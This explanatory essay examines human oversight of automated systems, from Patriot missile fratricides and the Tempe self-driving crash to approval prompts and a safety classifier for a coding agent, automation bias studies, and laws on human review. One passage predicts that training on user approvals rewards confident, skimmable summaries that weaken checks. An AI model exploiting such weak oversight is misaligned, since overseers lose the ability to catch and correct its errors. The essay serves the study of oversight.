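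Automatic fire suits an attack by many missiles at once, but in this war most of the objects in the sky were friendly. A Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Pentagon, reported nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days, according to Brookings. If the system misclassified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. This is only an illustration, because many sorties never came near a battery. The task force also found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software, MIT Technology Review reports.

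After the first shooting, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. Units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This created a human approval step, but not everyone understood it as one. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare. But because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired at the false track once it was ready, and its missile hit the F-18.

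An Army board recommended a reprimand for this officer because he hadn't terminated the engagement after the launch. His order to get ready was the last human act before the F-18 was hit, which made him easy to blame even though the system had turned that order into a launch. Hawley calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In the Tornado case, US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

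The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller for each engagement. This put a human in the loop, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a controller to approve each engagement. The MIT presentation puts one Iraqi missile's flight time at three to four minutes. Hawley writes that the change effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, and that by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. A longer war might have shown how many people the approval rule saved or left undefended.

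Hawley accepts that a large missile attack may require near-autonomous operation, because operators who tried to approve every shot would be overwhelmed. He objects to assuming that an operator's presence amounts to control. In his experience, decision makers claimed to meet the requirement for "positive human control" when they had little more than "a warm body" at the station. He thinks a system whose crew lacks adequate training is fully automated in practice.

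### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. A car can't wait for approval every time it steers or brakes, so this was a human-on-the-loop design.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last few seconds:

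| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian but didn't identify her correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

At 40 mph, a car travels about 70 feet in 1.2 seconds. A driver who has been looking elsewhere can hardly take in the scene, choose a response and slow the car in that distance. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but she would have needed to be watching before the system recognised the emergency.

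Once Uber's system judged that it couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits, it relied on the supervisor to act instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, even though an automatic brake can respond in a fraction of a second, faster than a supervisor can.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. Her phone records showed she had been streaming a television programme. Contributing causes included Uber's weak risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their growing complacency. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed video of operators at work. After the crash, it restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

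Dividing the blame this way is fairer than blaming only the operator. She should have watched the road, but Uber had made everyone's safety depend on her doing so and seldom checked whether she did.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, explained in 2024 how remote workers help its cars. When a car encounters a confusing situation, such as a blocked lane, it can send a question to one of them. The worker answers or proposes a path, but the software keeps driving and decides how to use the response.

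This reverses the usual roles, because the person advises and the system keeps authority over the car's movements. It also differs from supervision in Tempe, because the worker responds to particular questions and doesn't watch the whole journey.

Remote help is best suited to a car that has slowed down or stopped. If a remote worker needs ten seconds to understand the video, a car going 30 mph will have travelled 440 feet by then. The car therefore has to respond on its own when a child runs into the road.

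Even a stopped car can't always wait safely for a person to respond. After a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo said a surge of requests for confirmation had delayed responses and added to congestion. If ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 20 a minute. If 60 requests arrive a minute, the queue grows by 40 every minute, and the waiting cars may block an ambulance. A company therefore needs enough staff for its busiest hour, or cars that can clear the road without an answer.

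### Approval prompts in AI agents

The largest body of data on how people use these designs comes from AI agents that write and run code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for approval of each action by default, but users could let it run without asking.

New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic reads this as a move from approving each step to monitoring and intervening, or from in the loop to on the loop.

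That is plausible, although an interruption isn't necessarily a safety check. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Neither label covers this kind of oversight, which depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty.

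By August 2026, Anthropic had decided that asking users to approve each action was a poor default. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. A plan is a bigger and less frequent decision, and its flaws are presumably easier to see. Most prompts concern routine commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

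The company's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent, and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. A software classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session because of the limits of human attention.

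Anthropic sells the product and wanted to justify the change. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, and developers who would lose a month's work might look harder. The experiment used only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Even so, 13.6% is low enough to make a prompt for every action doubtful as a main safeguard.

In Claude Code's new default, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates as too risky, while the user can still interrupt. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user is therefore on the loop most of the time and moves into the loop when there are signs of trouble. Anthropic started making this the default for many Claude Code users on 14 August and announced in October that it would extend it to most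 of its Claude apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These figures come from one company and mostly from programmers, who can often restore an earlier version of a file. A patient who has lost a bed has no equivalent remedy.

### Singapore's checkpoints

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, offers organisations a middle course between approving every action and only watching. It says that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, and advises organisations to require approval at "significant checkpoints" instead. These include high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in health care, and irreversible ones, such as payments or permanent deletions. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint, for example when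 an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add other limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

Anthropic's February study suggests how much work this could save. Only 0.8% of agents' actions on the company's public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, the reviewer with 600 approvals would have about 5 left, with 96 minutes for each. That estimate is optimistic, because an AI model classified the actions and a reversible action can still be high-stakes. Even with 48 checkpoints a day, though, she would have the ten minutes that each proper check takes.

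The saving depends on where the checkpoints are. The order to ready the Patriot launchers was a decision to fire, but the officer who gave it didn't treat it as one. An organisation has to work out what each action will cause before deciding which actions need approval.

IMDA also wants organisations to train reviewers, keep requests short and clear, and audit whether approval still works. In the May edition, it added measures of how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Low rejection rates and short response times may be signs of rubber-stamping. The edition gives the example of a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which can read files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command, an instruction typed directly to the computer, can be permanent for a project, so one click can cover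 months of repeated commands.

The May edition also recommends denying an action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. This is sensible when the action is deleting a database, but in the bed case it would leave the bed empty until somebody answered. The hospital would therefore also need a second doctor to take the request if the first is busy.

### Matching the design to the task

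Liu and Xu match human authority to an action's risk. Risk is a good starting point, but it doesn't determine whether a person can exercise that authority. The hardest tasks are fast, dangerous and irreversible. A person can't approve each action in time or undo a mistake, so people must exercise control earlier, by testing the system, limiting where it operates and deciding when to switch it off. This approach is called human-in-command, and it may be the only kind of control that works for emergency braking.

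The table applies this reasoning to cases like those above. Its entries are judgments rather than measured thresholds.

| Task | Speed needed | Volume | Stakes | Reversible? | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning an intensive-care bed | Minutes | Low | Very high | Hardly | Human-in-the-loop, with a backup doctor |
| Permanently deleting patient records | Can wait | Low | High | No | Human-in-the-loop, with no action if nobody answers |
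| Making routine payments | Hours | High | Low to moderate | Sometimes | Timed veto, with individual approval for large or unusual payments |
| Editing draft documents | Seconds | Very high | Low | Yes | Human-on-the-loop, with saved versions |
| Guiding a stopped driverless car past an obstacle | Seconds to minutes | Usually low, with surges | Moderate to high | Partly | Remote human advice, with a safe fallback |
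| Emergency braking | Fractions of a second | Low | Very high | No | Automatic action under human-in-command |
| Firing at a possible missile in airspace with friendly aircraft | Seconds to minutes | Low | Very high | No | Human-in-the-loop if time allows, with independent identification |
| Defending against many missiles at once | Seconds | High | Very high | No | Human-on-the-loop within strict limits on place, time and target |

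## Why do human overseers let errors through?

A person can stop a mistake only if they notice it. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, although each command was on the screen in front of them. Reviewers may miss errors like these because they trust the system too much to check it, leave the thinking to it altogether, no longer expect anything to go wrong, or have lost the skill to spot them.

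### Following wrong advice

Automation bias also occurs outside hospitals. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their satnav into rivers, and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

To measure the bias, researchers have to know when the advice is wrong and what people would have done without it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, met these conditions with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a pen and a notebook cost €2.20 together, and the notebook costs €2 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

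In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 others could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It added a short explanation to each answer.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
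| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chatbot for about half of the puzzles. When they did and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

That last figure probably makes people look more gullible than they are. Participants chose when to ask the chatbot, and those who asked because they couldn't solve a puzzle would have struggled to check the answer. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because chance determined who had a chatbot and when it was wrong. A doctor knows more about her patients than these participants knew about puzzles, but she also has more reason to trust her software, which is presumably right far more than half the time.

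### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave think weak checking is only part of the explanation. They use "cognitive surrender" for cases in which a person adopts the machine's answer as their own without ever forming one themselves. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over one step, such as a multiplication, and keeps control of the rest.

Participants' confidence gives this idea some support. People who had the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. This matters for oversight because a doctor who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague before signing.

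Shaw and Nave also pooled their three experiments, which had 1,372 participants, and looked at the cases where a participant consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. Participants adopted the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

Shaw and Nave count all of the 73.2% as surrender, but their data can't show whether a person stopped thinking or thought badly. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation, worked through it and found it convincing would be in that group too. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* is also a preprint. Its chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, though the researchers planted the errors and a newer model could have delivered them just as confidently.

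### Looking without expecting trouble

People can also miss an error while looking straight at it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) demonstrates this with three test-track experiments, in which Volvo researchers had 106 drivers supervise a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act to avoid hitting it.

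Of 76 drivers supervising a driving system, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object they hit. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a Volvo presentation, gives the same counts. The drivers had explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so ordinary inattention doesn't explain the crashes. The researchers concluded that the drivers who crashed saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act.

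A driver on a test track may assume that the organisers won't let the car hit anything, so the crash rate on a public road could be lower. Still, the result is a problem for companies that monitor supervisors' attention, as Uber began to do after the Tempe crash, because an eye tracker would have recorded all 21 drivers as attentive. Similarly, a hospital can't tell from how long a recommendation was on a doctor's screen whether she considered that it might be wrong.

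### The colonoscopy study

Even an alert, sceptical doctor can't correct a system if she can no longer do the task herself. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this loss of skill in patients' results.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would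 have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The 95% confidence interval for the fall in detection rates is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Age and sex don't explain the fall. The later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both factors. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might miss more with or without AI. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which could mean that their rates that autumn were unusually high by chance.

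Some of the other results are harder to interpret. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure as before (0.062 and 0.063). With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% earlier without it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients or working conditions were different. Budzyń and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation, suggesting that earlier trials overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

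*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since looked for the same effect and not found it. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but after adjustment their later unaided work was no better or worse than at the start.

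Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial could also have missed a modest effect, because they measured polyps by eye instead of confirming adenomas in a laboratory, and some of their trainees did few procedures in the last phase. Deskilling among doctors is a reasonable worry, but for now it is supported by one suggestive study.

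### Why better automation makes the job harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using mainly industrial plants as examples. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch for and handle the situations that the designers couldn't foresee or didn't know how to program. Operators therefore no longer do the easy work that kept them in practice, but must take over when the work is hardest.

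Making an AI system more accurate can make its overseers more likely to miss the errors it still makes. Suppose a doctor reviews 40 recommendations in a shift. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, she meets an error about every 25 shifts. If engineers reduce that to once in 10,000, she meets one about every 250 shifts, or roughly once a year. She then gets almost no practice at recognising errors, and the ones that remain are unlikely to be obvious.

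Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to monitor a machine chosen because it does the job better than they do. If the hospital bought the software because doctors' survival estimates were worse, a doctor whose estimate differs from the software's has little reason to trust her own and can only judge whether the software's answer looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. A hospital that bought the software to save on staff is unlikely to want to pay for that training.

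Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents weakens the judgment needed to supervise them. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The position paper also predicts a feedback loop, though it reports no experiment of its own. Developers often train systems on users' approvals. A tired user approves whatever reads well, so the training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those make the next user's check even weaker. This could happen without anyone wanting weak oversight, as long as developers treat approval as a sign of success.

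### When a reviewer makes bad software acceptable

An organisation can benefit from having a reviewer even if she catches very little. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do the checking that such policies expect of them. He added that the policies also do harm, because officials and the public assume that a human reviewer has dealt with the software's faults, so governments can adopt faulty or controversial systems that people would otherwise have resisted.

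Expecting too much of a human reviewer can leave people worse off, even if the reviewer catches some errors. Suppose a council wrongly refuses benefits to 100 in every 10,000 applicants, and a supplier offers cheaper software that would wrongly refuse 200. The council would turn it down, but the supplier promises that an official will review every refusal, and the council expects her to catch most of the mistakes. She catches 20%, so the council now wrongly refuses 160 applicants, 60 more than before, all with an official's approval.

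Clyde (2021) argued in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that companies could escape the EU's rules on automated decisions by setting up a review department, without seriously reconsidering the technology. The SCHUFA ruling two years later made this harder. His example is content moderation on social networks, where software decides which posts are suspect and which of those a moderator will see. The moderator then ticks boxes under rules that somebody else wrote, while more posts wait.

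Clyde also argues that a company with enough staff to review every decision properly wouldn't need the automation. This is overstated, because checking an answer can take much less time than producing one. But it is true of the decision about the hospital bed if a proper check means reading the same chart and examining the same patient.

Green would keep human oversight but require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency adopted the system. In the benefits example, the council would have learned about the 20% before it signed the contract.

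### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who misses an error is also the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish wrote in 2019, the human may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". Blaming that person protects the technology and the people who built it.

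An Army board wanted to reprimand an officer after a Patriot missile hit an American jet. A similar case could easily arise in a hospital. If a doctor has 48 seconds to approve a transfer, can't see the survival estimates and approves the wrong patient, the log will show her name and the time, but not the manager's decision to give her 48 seconds.

An organisation that tries to close a responsibility gap by naming someone to answer for the system may create a crumple zone instead.

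Some overseers do deserve the blame, however. The operator in the Tempe crash was streaming a television programme when she should have been watching the road. One way to judge whether the person or the job is at fault is to check how other people do in the same job. If trained colleagues with the same screen and the same 48 seconds miss the same error eight times out of ten, the doctor who missed it did nothing unusual, and the hospital should investigate the job.

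### Is oversight useless, or only badly designed?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that all these failures come from jobs that nobody could do well. A Financial Times column carried in The Straits Times makes this case using airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades. After some disasters, airlines learned to teach pilots how each automated mode can fail and to encourage them to fly by hand now and then.

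Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the person does the task and the computer supervises. de Winter and co-authors at Delft University of Technology studied this arrangement in a driving simulator because they think people are probably unfit to supervise today's driving automation. The person drove, and the computer took over only if an eye tracker showed that the driver was distracted. Similarly, a hospital could have doctors allocate the bed and software warn them if they seem to have overlooked a patient.

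Performance does depend on the design, but that doesn't justify oversight as most organisations practise it. The reply can also become an excuse, since anyone can blame a failure on the last design and promise a better one. Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself, because a doctor who checks a very accurate system will rarely see it fail, however well the hospital designs the screen. The reply therefore holds only if better designs catch more errors, and researchers have tested some of them.

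### Remedies with some evidence

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested payment and feedback together. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

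Combining money with feedback produced the clearest improvement in these experiments, but people still followed wrong advice more than half the time. Because the two were combined, their separate effects are unknown. A hospital would also struggle to provide similar feedback, because a doctor who gives a bed to one patient may never learn what would have happened if another had got it.

Another remedy is to have people commit to their own judgment before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways to make people think first: a delay before the AI's answer appeared, and a button they had to press to see it. Overall, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, which gives a company that wants satisfied customers a reason to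 avoid them. Judging first also means that a doctor does all the work she would have done without the software, so it suits a few grave decisions better than many routine ones.

Explaining an AI system's recommendations has not helped people catch its errors as much as expected. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Mitchell and colleagues add that users seldom study the details and that an explanation can itself be wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a reason with every wrong answer, and most people who read a wrong answer followed it. An explanation is probably more useful when it contains something a doctor can quickly check, such as the date of the blood test behind an estimate.

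The evidence that lighter caseloads would help is indirect. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy with the chatbot available from 51.9% to 38.9%. People with the time limit followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without one (72.3% and 74.6%). The limit seems to have hurt them more after they rejected a wrong answer, when only about three in ten found the right one, compared with about seven in ten across all three experiments. More time may therefore help reviewers correct errors without making them more likely to suspect them.

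### Remedies that are still proposals

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes using checkpoints similar to those in Singapore's framework for AI agents to reduce reviewers' workload, and relaxing the requirements for agents that prove reliable. But a reviewer who sees only the most reliable agents' work will hardly ever see an error, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

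Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers state their reasons before they approve something important, for example by answering "what evidence would change your mind?" They report no trial of this. This requirement might make a doctor stop and think, or she might paste in the same sentence every time. Because she has already seen the recommendation, she may just look for reasons to agree with it.

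They also suggest planting known errors in the system's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays. A reviewer who missed an error could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. The hospital would need many planted errors to learn much about one doctor. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If she catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. If she approved a planted error, the software would also have to cancel it before it reached a patient.

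Planting errors is a more convincing way to measure oversight than to improve it. Planted errors might keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. For the same reason, a doctor who sees a planted error every day may be better at catching those than a real error that comes once a year.

Organisations could also watch for warning signs in reviewers' behaviour, such as approvals that get faster while the work gets more complicated. Volvo's follow-up, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), used data from 54 of the test-track drivers in developing an algorithm to predict who was likely to crash. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. A doctor who knows that fast approvals count against her can also make hers look slower by leaving the window open while she does something else.

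Regular unaided practice may not be enough to prevent deskilling, although the pilots' example and Mitchell and colleagues both support it. In the Polish study, doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 procedures (47%) without the software after it was introduced. If the software did cause their detection rate to fall, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. Doctors may need longer blocks of practice, or feedback on what they missed. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work under different arrangements. Such a trial could compare working without the software on alternate days with working without it for whole months.

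## Which decisions do laws and institutions reserve for people?

Lawmakers who want people involved in a decision have to specify what those people must do. Some rules require a person to make the decision. Others let a machine decide but entitle the person affected to a human review. Others require only that someone be able to stop the machine. The loosest rules let the machine act as long as a human remains responsible for what it does.

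If software gave the hospital's last intensive-care bed to patient B with no doctor involved, the hospital would break the strictest type of rule, even if B was the right choice. The hospital could satisfy the loosest type by keeping a manager's name on file.

### Refusing treatment and firing workers

California has one of the clearest laws reserving a decision for people. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to check whether a requested treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide what is medically necessary. They must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

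The ban on software decisions doesn't mention approvals. This makes sense for an insurer, because a wrong approval costs the company money, while a wrong refusal can leave the patient without treatment. The same rule wouldn't work for the hospital's last bed, where approving patient B means refusing patient A.

The list of things the physician must consider matters because a doctor's signature alone may mean very little. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer program to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time over the two months. An insurer subject to SB 1120 would struggle to defend 1.2 seconds, since nobody can consider a clinical history that fast. But the law sets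 no minimum time, so an insurer could much more easily defend a two-minute review, even though it might not be much better.

On 30 September 2026, California also enacted a ban on firing workers by AI alone. California statutes normally take effect the following January. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work, SB 7, in October 2025.

A ban on AI-only decisions is weaker than a rule that a physician must decide, because software can still do nearly all the work. Suppose a delivery company's software picks 40 drivers to dismiss for late deliveries, and a manager signs all 40 letters in one morning. A person took part in every dismissal, but whether that helps the drivers depends on how much the manager has to find out before the decision counts as hers.

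### A person to appeal to

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, has applied since May 2018. It is worded as a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", but AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, as do EU data protection authorities. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

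An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 may therefore give an online loan applicant only a right to a human review after the software has refused the loan.

The word "solely" encourages companies to add a token reviewer, as Clyde warned. In 2018 guidelines, the data protection authorities tried to prevent this by requiring a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Even with a good reviewer, a right to review corrects mistakes only one appeal at a time, as Huq objected.

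In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The change would have let a company treat full automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. AK Europa objected that this would abandon the general ban. The first compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appears to have dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

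The Council of the European Union was still revising its position in late May, when it circulated its *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the EU adopts an amendment.

### Being able to stop the machine

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education, policing and emergency patient triage. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

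- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

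All of this concerns what an overseer can do, so a hospital whose software assigned beds by itself could comply if a trained doctor could intervene, though it might be hard to call her oversight effective if she was always busy elsewhere. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias also looks weak, because explicit instructions didn't keep some drivers from crashing in the Volvo experiments. Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, so it doesn't require proof that oversight works, which Green asked for.

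The article does require human confirmation of each decision in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is most likely to get someone detained.

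None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU split its changes to the AI Act from the rest of the omnibus to postpone them in time (law firm Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The Council confirmed a deal with the European Parliament on 13 May (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*), and the change entered into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

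The delay gives companies and standards bodies more time to work out how to comply. In the meantime, people refused a job can't rely on Article 14.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the current version of a directive first issued in 2012, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not require a human to approve every lethal strike, though people often assume it does.

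The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every situation. On this reading, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. This is human-in-command, and it may be the most control people can keep against a barrage of missiles.

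The directive also sets some firmer requirements. Weapons must pass realistic tests, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships from sudden or mass attacks don't need this approval, as long as they don't target people.

A larger gap is that the directive doesn't cover cyberspace capabilities, mines or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that only recommends targets is presumably excluded, because it doesn't fire anything. But if an officer approves 80 recommended targets in an hour, the software may have more influence over who dies than the missile's guidance system does.

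A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. In July, Tan (2026) pointed to a continuing lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

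The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current practice as human-in-the-loop but envisions systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is partly about the future, but the official's assurance doesn't reserve any future decisions for people.

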